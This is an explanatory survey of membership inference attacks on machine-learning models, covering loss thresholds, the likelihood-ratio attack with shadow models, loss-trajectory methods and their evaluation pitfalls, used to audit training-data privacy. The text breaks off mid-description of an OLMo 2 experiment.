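# Membership inference against large language models using loss trajectories and many shadow models

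## What membership inference tests, and what a loss trajectory is

Membership inference is the task of deciding, by examining a trained machine-learning model, whether an item was in its training data. For a large language model, the item is a piece of text. Privacy researchers use membership inference to measure how much a model reveals about the people whose data it was trained on. For example, if every record in a training set comes from patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the set also learns that person's diagnosis. Publishers want to know whether a developer trained on their books, and benchmark makers whether their test questions were in the training data.

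Membership inference comes from computer security, so researchers call any such test a *membership inference attack*, even when a developer is auditing its own model. The model under test is the *target model*. A text from its training data is a *member*, and any other text is a *non-member*.

### The membership game

In the basic experiment, a tester who can query a trained model has to guess whether a given text was in its training set. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives an early formal version, and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a close variant. A challenger draws a training set at random from a large population of examples, trains a model on it and then flips a coin. On heads the challenger picks an example from the training set, and on tails a fresh one from the same population.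 The tester receives the example and may query the model and draw more examples from the population before answering.

A tester who ignores the model will be right half the time. Yeom and colleagues therefore define the tester's *advantage* as twice the probability of a correct answer, minus one, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a tester who is always right.

Yeom and colleagues show that when members and non-members come from the same population, the coin is equally likely to be heads or tails whatever the example is, so any advantage has to come from the model. Without this condition, a tester can score well by noticing that the two groups are different sorts of text, and learn nothing about the model.

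*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on language models, describes two practical forms of the game, fixed-record and fixed-model. In the fixed-record form, the researcher trains many models, flipping a coin each time to decide whether to include the same text. In the fixed-model form, the researcher trains one model and tests many texts, only some of which were in its training data. Most work on large models uses the fixed-model form because pre-training them is so expensive.

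### From token losses to one number

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\ell_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

A token's loss is near 0 when the model gives it a probability near 1, and rises as the probability falls. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "Membership inference attack" as an example. Pythia, a family of open language models often used in this research, splits it into four tokens: "Members", "hip", "inference" and "attack". If a model gave these tokens the invented probabilities 0.01, 0.5, 0.2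 and 0.8, their losses in natural logarithms would be 4.61, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22.

The loss of the whole text is usually the average of its token losses:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t = \frac{4.61 + 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22}{4} = 1.78$$

Dividing by $T$, the number of tokens, makes a long text comparable with a short one. In the example, almost two thirds of the total comes from the first token, which the model had to predict without context. If another model gave "Members" a probability of 0.04 and left the other three unchanged, the average would fall to 1.44, but the average alone would not show which token's probability had changed.

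### The loss-threshold attack

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss on the training texts, so members should on average have lower losses than non-members. In the simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues analyse, the tester calls a text a member if its average loss is below a threshold. The tester queries the target model once and needs no other model.

The attack's success depends on *overfitting*, the gap between a model's loss on fresh data and its loss on the training data. Yeom and colleagues prove that in some settings the attacker's advantage is proportional to this gap. They also prove that overfitting is not necessary, since a maliciously altered training procedure can produce a model that generalises well and still reveals exactly which examples it was trained on.

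A single loss threshold doesn't account for differences in how hard texts are to predict. Chang and colleagues point out that a non-member full of repeated, predictable tokens can have a very low loss, while a member that mixes several languages can have a high one. The attack will wrongly label the repetitive text a member and the multilingual text a non-member.

Carlini and colleagues tested this attack on an image classifier that they had trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where it should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, while among the 1% with the highest losses it was right every time. A high loss is therefore better evidence that an example was absent from the training data than a low loss is that it was present. The attack did worse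 on text, with an accuracy of 50.0% against a small GPT-2 language model trained for 20 passes over half a million sentences.

The likelihood-ratio attack is a fairer test because it accounts for how hard each text is to predict. It compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of other models, some trained with that text and some without it.

### AUC and the true-positive rate

Most attacks give each text a score, and the tester accuses the texts that score above a chosen threshold. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members the tester accuses, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members the tester accuses. A stricter threshold lowers both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the *AUC*, equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to random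 guessing, and an AUC of 1 to perfect separation.

The AUC is convenient because it needs no choice of threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Carlini and colleagues note that more than half of the score comes from false-positive rates above 50%. They compare a hypothetical attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses on the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious breach of privacy.

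Another reason for auditors to insist on very low false-positive rates is that members may be rare among the texts they check. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidate texts are members, an attack with a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 1% flags 100 members and 990 non-members, so about nine in ten of the texts it flags are non-members. An attack with a TPR of only 5% at an FPR of 0.01% flags 50 members and about ten non-members, so about five in six of the texts it flags are members.

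Researchers therefore report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, often 1% or 0.1%. Guessing gives a TPR equal to the FPR, so an attack with a TPR of 1% at an FPR of 1% does no better than guessing. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss-threshold attack had a TPR of 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. Measuring a low FPR also requires many non-members. An FPR of 0.01% is one false positive in ten thousand non-members, so a test set of a few hundred texts is too small to measure it.

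### Two meanings of "loss trajectory"

Reducing a model's losses to a single average discards most of the information a tester could use. Researchers have tried to recover that information in two ways, and have used the term "loss trajectory" for both. The table below extends the four-token example with invented losses from two earlier stages of training.

| Stage of training | "Members" | "hip" | "inference" | "attack" | Average |
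|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 7.00 | 4.20 | 6.00 | 5.20 | 5.60 |
| Middle | 5.50 | 1.30 | 2.90 | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| End | 4.61 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.78 |

The four token losses in each row show how well a single model predicts the text from left to right. Chang and colleagues call this the next-token loss sequence. Glänte's master's thesis, *Semantically Aware Attacks on Text-based Models* (2025), builds on their work and uses the term "next-token loss trajectories". *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) uses *per-token loss vector*, which avoids the confusion.

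The last column, from top to bottom, shows the loss of the whole text as training proceeds. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the phrase "loss trajectory" this meaning in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*. They worked on image classifiers, which produce one loss per picture rather than a sequence of token losses, so the phrase was not ambiguous. Their idea was that a member and a non-member can end training with equally small losses even if those losses changed differently during training. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), a comparison of attacks, lists their method as the "Loss Trajectory Attack". Pollock, Shilov and colleagues also analyse the loss trajectories of individual training examples in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*.

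In a third usage, a loss trajectory is the loss on a single token over the course of training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), a study of how language models learn, plots these "token loss trajectories" and finds that the loss on a given token tends to drop within a fairly short stretch of training.

From here on, *per-token loss vector* means the loss at each token of a text under one model, and *training-time loss trajectory* means the loss of one text at successive stages of training. Anyone who can obtain token probabilities from the finished model can compute the vector, but computing the trajectory requires saved copies of the model from earlier in training, or some substitute for them.

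### Weak attacks and misleading test sets

The first broad tests on pre-trained language models used attacks that need no shadow models, which are extra models the tester trains to imitate the target. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five of these attacks on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. One used the raw loss, and another subtracted the loss under a ready-made model from a different developer. The other three adjusted the loss for how far the text compresses, compared it with the loss on slightly altered copies of the text, or averaged it over only the text's least likely tokens. Members came from the training split of the Pile, the public corpus Pythia was trained on, and non-members came from its held-out test split.

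Across the whole Pile, the five attacks on the largest model had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56. No attack on any model exceeded 0.6 on any single type of text except GitHub code, where the best reached about 0.7.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that developers usually pass over a huge pre-training corpus only about once, which leaves little trace of any one text. On a separate family of models, the attacks improved steadily as the number of passes rose. The second is that non-members often share text with members. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in a held-out Wikipedia text also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in a GitHub text. When the researchers kept only non-members with little overlap, one attack's AUC on biomedical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

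That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter also changes what kind of text the non-members are. Meeus and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, without access to any language model, and it scored 0.78 on the same filtered set of biomedical papers. Under the milder filter it still scored 0.68 on GitHub code, so differences in word use probably explain much of the GitHub exception.

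The same problem undermined several more optimistic papers, whose members came from before a model's training cutoff date and whose non-members came from after it. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by using Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards as non-members, which raised the AUC of the best attack on the largest model from 0.58 to 0.80. Meeus and colleagues then applied their word-count classifier to existing date-based test sets. On WikiMIA, a popular set of Wikipedia excerpts, it reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with the 0.74 that the set's creators had reported for their attack on a 30-billion-parameter model. The most useful words were years such as 2014 and 2023. On a set of copyrighted books, the classifier reached 0.94, helped by changes in formatting.

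The survey counts at least ten new attacks that relied on test sets of this kind. Attacks that score high on these sets may be detecting membership, but nobody can tell that apart from detecting the date. Meeus and colleagues ran older and newer attacks on random splits of the Pile, excluding GitHub, and every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.54.

Random splits therefore gave a consistent answer, but it had more than one possible cause. A single pass over the training data may leave almost nothing to detect. Meeus and colleagues found some evidence for this in a model whose developers had inserted artificial passages into the training data. The best attack reached 0.70 on passages that occurred 1,000 times and only 0.58 on those that occurred ten times. Alternatively, the attacks may have been too crude. In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) look for the signal in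 a model's internal activations instead of its output. Duan and colleagues had not tried the likelihood-ratio attack, the strongest known attack on image classifiers, because it requires training many copies of a model, which they judged often intractable at this scale.

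## The likelihood-ratio attack and why it needs many shadow models

Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which judges each text separately by comparing the target model's loss on it with the losses of many shadow models. A text's IN models are the shadow models that trained on it, and its OUT models are the rest. The main experiments used image classifiers, with labelled pictures instead of texts, but the method is the same.

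### A test between two hypotheses

The loss on a text varies between training runs because each run starts from different random weights and trains on a different set of other texts. A training procedure can produce one population of models from data that contains the text and another from data that doesn't. The tester has to decide which population the target model came from.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the test that catches members most often at a given false-positive rate. Suppose the tester is willing to mistake 0.1% of non-members for members. The tester divides the probability of the observed model if the text is a member by its probability if the text is a non-member, and labels the text a member if this ratio exceeds a threshold chosen to meet the 0.1% limit.

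Applying the lemma directly would require the probability of every possible setting of a network's parameters, which nobody can compute. Carlini and colleagues therefore reduce each model to one number, its score on the text. The lemma then guarantees the best result only among tests that use that number. This restriction may weaken the attack only slightly. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) cites a 2019 proof by Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues that the best possible attack depends on the model only through the loss.

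### The steps of the attack

1. The tester gathers a pool of texts that includes the ones to test, and draws many random halves of it. Each text falls into about half of these training sets.
2. The tester trains one shadow model on each half, copying the target's training procedure as closely as possible.
3. For each text, the tester records its score under every shadow model and separates the IN scores from the OUT scores.
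4. The tester calculates the mean and variance of each group. These four numbers define two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves, one for IN and one for OUT.
5. The tester looks up the target model's score on the text and divides the height of the IN curve at that point by the height of the OUT curve.

Testers usually work with the logarithm of this ratio. If $s$ is the target's score, $\mu$ a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation, then

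$$\log \Lambda = \frac{(s-\mu_{\text{out}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{out}}^2} - \frac{(s-\mu_{\text{in}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{in}}^2} + \log\frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{in}}}$$

The first term grows as the target's score moves away from the typical OUT score, and the second grows as it moves away from the typical IN score. The third corrects for any difference in width between the two curves. A positive result is evidence of membership, and a negative one is evidence against it.

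### Two texts worked through

The following invented figures use the average loss as the score.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss under IN models | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Mean loss under OUT models | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation (both groups) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss under the target model | 2.85 | 2.0 |

For text A, the formula gives

$$\frac{(2.85-3.0)^2}{0.02} - \frac{(2.85-2.8)^2}{0.02} = 1.125 - 0.125 = +1.0$$

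and for text B

$$\frac{(2.0-2.0)^2}{0.02} - \frac{(2.0-1.9)^2}{0.02} = 0 - 0.5 = -0.5$$

Text B has the lower loss, so a plain loss threshold ranks it as the likelier member, and any threshold that flags A also flags B. LiRA ranks A as the likelier member because the target predicts A better than most OUT models do. B is easier to predict, but the target's loss on it is exactly what a model that never trained on it would have.

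A log-ratio of +1 is still weak evidence. It means the target's loss is 2.7 times as probable if A is a member as if it is not. A would have a 73% chance of being a member if half of the candidate texts were members, but under 3% if one in a hundred were.

When the two standard deviations are equal, the gap between the IN and OUT means, measured in standard deviations, determines how detectable a text is. The gap is two standard deviations for A and one for B. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that then puts the TPR at about 14% for A and 2% for B at an FPR of 0.1%. Even a perfectly calibrated tester would therefore usually miss each text at that FPR. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) similarly proves, for a wider family of distributions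 than the Gaussian, that a text's vulnerability to LiRA with unlimited shadow models depends only on the location and scale of its score distributions.

### The Gaussian assumption and the rescaled score

A fitted Gaussian curve extends beyond the observed scores, which lets the tester estimate rarer events. The tester could instead count how many OUT models have a loss as low as the target's, but with 128 OUT models the smallest nonzero share is 1 in 128, or 0.8%, which is too coarse for an FPR of 0.1%.

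This works only if the scores roughly follow the curve. An image classifier's probability $p$ for the correct label does not, because it cannot exceed 1 and for most training pictures it lies very close to 1. The loss, $-\log p$, bunches up near 0 in the same way. Carlini and colleagues therefore use the logit:

$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to almost indistinguishable losses of 0.010 and 0.001, but to clearly different logits of 4.6 and 6.9. On CIFAR-10, the AUC stayed between 68% and 72% whether the attack used the loss, the probability or different ways of calculating the logit, but the TPR at low FPRs changed by orders of magnitude.

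Text does not seem to need this rescaling. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested both scores on a model with 140 million parameters, using 128 shadow models. The average loss gave an AUC of 0.678, and the average logit gave 0.576. One likely reason is that a text's loss is an average over many tokens, which makes its distribution closer to a bell shape and keeps it away from 0.

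If the scores are not Gaussian, the Neyman–Pearson guarantee no longer holds, because the ratio uses the wrong densities. The ratio can still rank texts usefully, and a tester who measures the FPR on known non-members will still get a correct figure. An FPR calculated from the Gaussian curve alone is much less reliable, because if the real distribution has heavier tails, non-members will reach extreme scores more often than the curve predicts.

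The attack tolerates moderate departures from a Gaussian distribution. Brännvall applied a standard test of normality to about 128 IN and 128 OUT scores per example. For one CIFAR-10 network, about 6% of examples failed, close to the 5% that would fail by chance if every distribution were Gaussian. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes, 74% of the IN distributions failed, yet the Gaussian attacks still did better than the alternatives when there were enough shadow models. Brännvall attributes this to the target's score usually falling in the middle of the distribution, where the Gaussian curve fits well. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related attack with 254 shadow models. Performance fell gradually from the third of examples with the most Gaussian scores to the third with the least Gaussian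 scores.

### The original results

In the main experiment, Carlini and colleagues trained each CIFAR target on 25,000 images, half of the pool, and attacked it with 256 shadow models. They did the same with their GPT-2 model, whose training sentences came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. The table compares LiRA's TPR with the best TPR among the earlier attacks they re-ran.

| Data | LiRA, 0.001% FPR | Best earlier attack, 0.001% FPR | LiRA, 0.1% FPR | Best earlier attack, 0.1% FPR |
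|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 0.1% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.2% | 0.9% | 27.6% | 7.4% |
| WikiText-103 | 0.09% | 0.02% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The 0.1% columns are more stable for images, because each CIFAR target has 25,000 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.001% allows less than one false positive. The improvement was much smaller on text than on images, even though the language model was trained for 20 epochs.

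Much of the gain on images came from using the spread of the scores as well as their means. On CIFAR-10, setting a separate threshold for each image, halfway between its IN and OUT means, raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 0% to 1.7%. Switching to the logit raised it only to 1.9%, but fitting Gaussians to the logits raised it to 5.6%. Querying the target model on mirrored and shifted copies of each image, like those it had trained on, raised it to 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, the logit alone lowered the TPR from 7.4% to 2.8%, but adding the Gaussians raised it to 24.1%. The test can also use several scores per example, such as the losses of individual tokens in text.

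The attack works best on unusual examples. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual pictures to the CIFAR-10 training data. For each one, they divided the gap between its IN and OUT means by the sum of the two standard deviations. By this measure, text A scores 1 and text B scores 0.5. Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures clustered tightly around 0, while pictures with randomly assigned labels scored far higher, because a model is unlikely to predict a wrong label for a picture unless it trained on that picture with that label.

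Later work suggests that LiRA's reported performance depends heavily on how closely the target model fits its training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 256 shadow models. The baseline classifier was 94% accurate on new pictures, but its average loss on them was 71 times its average loss on the training pictures. Against this classifier, LiRA had a TPR of 10.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. Stronger measures against overfitting cut the TPR to 2.7% without reducing accuracy. Adding pretraining on another dataset raised accuracy to 97% and cut the TPR to 0.5%.

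Carlini and colleagues set the accusation threshold using the target's scores on known members and non-members, which an outside tester would not have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it from the shadow models, treating each in turn as a stand-in target. On the better-regularised CIFAR-10 classifier, they aimed for an FPR of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. If only 1% of candidates were members, about a third of the accusations would be wrong. Over 12 repetitions that differed only in their random seeds, the attack flagged 4,833 different pictures at least once, but only 367 every time. The ranking of pictures by vulnerability was more stable than the list of accused pictures.

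### The offline version

The attack described so far is *online* LiRA, which needs IN models for every text it tests. To test a new text after the shadow models are trained, the tester has to train more models that include it. *Offline* LiRA uses only OUT models, so the tester can train them in advance and apply them to any text that was not in their training data. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) attributes the offline attack's strength entirely to its separate OUT distribution for each example, and its computational demands entirely to the models needed to estimate that distribution.

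Without an IN curve there is no ratio to calculate. The tester instead works out how surprising the target's score would be if the text were a non-member. When the score is the loss, this is the share of the OUT curve that lies above the target's loss:

$$\Lambda_{\text{off}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{out}} - s}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The target's loss on text A is 1.5 standard deviations below the OUT mean, which gives a score of 0.93. On text B it equals the OUT mean, which gives 0.5. Offline LiRA therefore also ranks A above B.

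The offline score can be wrong because it ignores how much training on the text would have lowered its loss. If text A's IN mean were 2.5 instead of 2.8, the offline score would still be 0.93, but the online log-ratio would drop from +1 to −5, because a loss of 2.85 would be much higher than expected for a member.

Estimates of the gap between the offline and online attacks vary. Carlini and colleagues found that at an FPR of 0.1%, the offline TPR was at most 20% lower than the online one for the same number of shadow models. For Jebreel and Sánchez's baseline CIFAR-10 classifier, the offline TPR was 3.3% and the online TPR was 10.3%, although their online attack used twice as many models. Brännvall tested both versions with 64 shadow models on 12 combinations of dataset and network, covering images and tabular data. At an FPR of 1%, the average TPR was 26.6% online and 21.6% offline. Replacing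 the missing IN curve with a typical one, estimated from the other examples in the pool, raised the offline average to 24.6%.

Jälkö and colleagues point out an advantage of offline scores. If the OUT scores are Gaussian, an offline threshold gives the same false-positive rate for every text, because the formula puts every OUT distribution on the same scale. A single threshold on the log-ratios, which testers usually apply to all texts, gives different rates for different texts. With a threshold of +3, a tester would wrongly flag text A as a member for 0.6% of the models trained without it, but text B for only 0.02%. The reported false-positive rate is an average of such rates.

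### Why each text needs dozens of models

Online LiRA estimates two means and two variances for each text, and the variances are harder to estimate. With eight shadow models, each text has about four IN scores and four OUT scores. A standard deviation estimated from four scores is typically off by about 40%, compared with 13% for 32 scores and 6% for 128.

These errors matter because the formula divides by the variance. If the tester estimated text A's standard deviation as 0.05 instead of 0.1, the text's log-ratio would rise from 1 to 4. With four scores, about one standard deviation estimate in seven is less than half the true value. Among thousands of texts, many will therefore look like near-certain members by chance. They will rank near the top, where mistakes must be rare for the attack to have a low FPR.

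The means are easier to estimate but still need several models. The average of four scores has an error of about half a standard deviation, which is half the gap between text B's IN and OUT means. With 32 scores, the error falls to less than a fifth of the gap.

Experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA's TPR dropped quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models and improved little with more. Below 64, the attack did better when all examples shared one IN variance and one OUT variance, so that it had to estimate only the two means for each example. With shared variances, 16 models performed nearly as well as the best version of the attack. When there are many models, sharing variances lowers the TPR, because some examples vary more than others. With 1,024 shadow models, the TPR fell from 8.4% to 7.9%.

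Brännvall compared attacks that estimate between one and four numbers per example, using 4 to 254 shadow models. At low FPRs, the simpler attacks did better with eight models, while the full four-number version did better with 254. The order reversed somewhere between 32 and 64 models. He blends shared and per-example variances instead of switching abruptly from one to the other, giving each example's own variance more weight as the number of models grows. With 32 models, this raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

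### One pool of models for every text

The attack needs dozens or hundreds of shadow models per text, which is practical only because texts can share them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models, each on a random half of a pool of 50,000 pictures. Each model is an IN model for every picture in its half and an OUT model for all the others, so testing another picture from the pool requires only its scores under the existing models. Training 256 separate models for each picture would have meant 12.8 million models. At six minutes each, the 256 shared models took about 26 hours to train, though training times are very different for language models. Any of these models can also serve as the target while the others act as its shadow models, which lets researchers repeat the attack on many targets.

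The drawback is that the shadow models resemble one another more than models trained on independent data would. Jälkö and colleagues apply a standard correction from survey sampling. If each model trains on $N$ examples from a pool of $N_+$, then the part of the variance that comes from the choice of training data shrinks by a factor of

$$f = 1 - \frac{N}{N_+}$$

When each model trains on a random half of the pool, $f$ is one half. If all the variation in text A's loss came from the choice of data, independently drawn training sets would give a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of the 0.1 measured in the pool, and the AUC for that text would be 0.84 instead of 0.92. On census records and medical images, the researchers confirmed that the uncorrected AUC overstated vulnerability more as each training set took up a larger share of the pool. Some variation comes from random weights and the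 order of the data, which the pool does not affect, so multiplying the whole variance by $1/f$ can overcorrect. Jälkö and colleagues suggest training models on two different fractions of the pool to separate these two sources of variation.

Carlini and colleagues had checked a related concern, that the attack might work only because the shadow models' data overlapped with the target's. They trained 128 OUT models on data with no overlap, and the success rate did not change. But those models were trained on 50,000 pictures from a pool of about 270,000. At that fraction, the correction would change the standard deviation by only about 10%, so the test is weak evidence about the bias that random halves introduce. The TPR did fall when the shadow models' pictures came from a different source than the target's.

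## Following a text's loss over the course of training

LiRA uses the target model only after training has ended, and compensates by training many shadow models. TrajectoryMIA, an attack by Liu and colleagues, instead uses how the loss on an example changes during training, and needs only one shadow model.

They designed it for pictures that end training with near-zero loss whether or not the classifier trained on them. Among pictures with a final loss below 0.02, non-members had lower losses earlier in training than members did. The researchers' explanation is that a non-member with a tiny loss is usually an easy picture, whereas many members are harder pictures that the classifier had to learn gradually. On average, the classifier's prediction stopped changing after 26.1 epochs (passes through the training data) for non-members and 35.4 for members. Of two pictures that end with the same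 small loss, the one that was easy from the start is therefore less likely to be a member.

### The four stages of TrajectoryMIA

An outside tester usually has only the finished model, not the copies saved during training that are needed to compute a loss trajectory. TrajectoryMIA builds a substitute trajectory by *knowledge distillation*, which trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The tester needs auxiliary data that resembles the target model's training data, and divides it into a shadow set and a distillation set.

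1. The tester trains a shadow model on half of the shadow set and keeps the other half as known non-members.
2. The tester trains one student to imitate the target and another to imitate the shadow model, using the distillation set for both. The students learn only from their teachers' probabilities, not from the correct labels. The tester saves a copy of each student after every epoch.
3. For each example in the shadow set, the tester records the loss under every saved copy of the shadow model's student, and under the shadow model itself. The tester knows which of these examples are members, and trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart from their losses.
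4. The tester records the same losses for a candidate example, using the target and its student, and gives them to the trained network, which returns a membership score.

With $N$ epochs of distillation, the network's input is a list of $N+1$ losses:

$$\big(L_1(x),\; L_2(x),\; \ldots,\; L_N(x),\; L_{\text{target}}(x)\big)$$

where $L_i(x)$ is the loss on example $x$ under the student's copy from epoch $i$.

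The tester trained the shadow model and could have saved its real trajectory, but distills it anyway so that the network learns from the same kind of trajectory it will later classify. Real and distilled trajectories can have different shapes, for example because a student needs fewer epochs when the distillation set is large. On CINIC-10, a set of 270,000 small pictures in ten classes, using the shadow model's real trajectory instead lowered the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 5.3% to 2.8%.

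The student never trains on the candidate, so its losses cannot show the moment at which the target learned it. They probably work mainly as a measure of how hard the candidate is to predict, against which the network can judge the target's own loss. Liu and colleagues' tests with parts of the input removed fit this reading:

| Losses given to the network (CINIC-10) | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Student's last copy only | 0.1% |
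| Student's last copy and the target | 1.2% |
| All copies of the student | 1.7% |
| All copies of the student and the target | 5.3% |

Some evidence of membership does pass from teacher to student, since the student's losses alone did better than guessing.

### Results on classifiers

Liu and colleagues compared TrajectoryMIA with five earlier attacks, each of which used at most one shadow model. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for one network design, ResNet-56.

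| Data | TrajectoryMIA | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 7.3% | 1.5% |

They also ran online LiRA with 256 shadow models on CINIC-10, where it had a TPR of 5.0% and an AUC of 0.793, compared with 5.3% and 0.819 for TrajectoryMIA. With only the 128 OUT models, LiRA's TPR was 2.1%. In this comparison, LiRA queried the target once per picture, without the altered copies that strengthened it in the original experiments.

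TrajectoryMIA can compete with LiRA while using one shadow model instead of 256 because the two attacks estimate different things. LiRA estimates separate IN and OUT distributions for every example, which takes many models. TrajectoryMIA trains a network on thousands of examples to learn one rule, then applies that rule to every example. This takes much less compute, but it works only if what the network learned from the shadow model also holds for the target.

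The results also depended on favourable conditions. The CINIC-10 target was 97.4% accurate on its 10,000 training pictures but 60.7% accurate on new ones. With 30,000 training pictures, the gap shrank to 21 percentage points and the attack's TPR fell to 2.8%. Cutting the distillation set from 220,000 pictures to 20,000 lowered the TPR from 5.3% to 1.8%, although the student's accuracy hardly changed.

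### How far the two attacks agree

*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* compared seven attacks, including these two, on classifiers of images and tabular data. Each run of LiRA involved training 20 shadow models and took 580 minutes on a GPU, while a run of the loss-trajectory attack took 17 minutes.

Neither attack was consistently better. On ResNet-56 classifiers, the loss-trajectory attack had a higher TPR than LiRA at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-100 (4.2% against 3.4%), but a lower one on CIFAR-10 (0.2% against 0.5%). On a VGG-16 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, LiRA reached 14.0% and the loss-trajectory attack 3.1%. The rule that the loss-trajectory attack learns can also fail. On a third architecture, a single run of the attack had an AUC of 0.497, no better than guessing, while a majority vote over repeated runs reached 0.961.

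The attacks also caught different members. The researchers ran each attack six times with different random seeds and measured the overlap between two attacks as the number of members both caught divided by the number at least one caught. At an FPR of 10%, the overlap was generally below 0.4 counting members caught in any run, and below 0.1 counting only members caught in all six. At an FPR of 0.1%, no pair of attacks had an overlap above 0.08 counting only members caught in all six. LiRA overlapped most with an attack that used the same shadow models. The loss-trajectory attack overlapped more with attacks that compare the target's loss directly with a shadow model's.

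Two runs of the same attack often detected different members, with an average overlap below 0.4 at an FPR of 10%, so low overlap between two attacks does not prove that they detect different kinds of member. Combining attacks gives better evidence that they do. On CIFAR-10, merging LiRA, the loss-trajectory attack and two others raised the AUC to about 0.86, whereas merging repeated runs of any one of them never gave an AUC above 0.67. Each attack therefore contributed something that more runs of the others did not. LiRA might have caught more of the members that the other attacks found if it had used the 64 or more shadow models it needs to work well. The researchers also set every threshold using the true membership labels, which an outside tester would not have.

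Both attacks failed when the auxiliary data was unlike the target's. The researchers trained target models on the part of CINIC-10 from ImageNet, a large image collection, and shadow models on the part from CIFAR-10. All four attacks they had combined then had AUCs between 0.499 and 0.506.

### Why a single pass leaves one informative step

TrajectoryMIA relies on the model learning members gradually over dozens of epochs. Most language models pass over their pre-training corpus only about once, so each text contributes to only one training update unless it has duplicates.

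The invented figures below show two models' loss on one text during training. One model saw the text between checkpoints 2 and 3, and the other had the same training without it.

| Checkpoint | Trained with the text | Trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2.86 | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 2.86 | 0.02 |

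The losses at checkpoints 1 and 2 show only how hard the text is to predict. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the loss falls by 0.15 in the model trained on the text and by 0.05 in the model trained without it. The gap between the two models' losses then shrinks, and a tester who has only checkpoint 6 must detect a difference of 0.02.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this pattern in OLMo 2 1B, an open one-billion-parameter language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the model's training data and the order in which it was used. The researchers re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training and replaced a small part of the data with 7,814 inserted documents. They chose each one by coin flip from a pair of documents similar in source, length and difficulty. The institute's released model, trained from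 the same random seed on otherwise identical data, served as a control that was not trained on the inserted documents.

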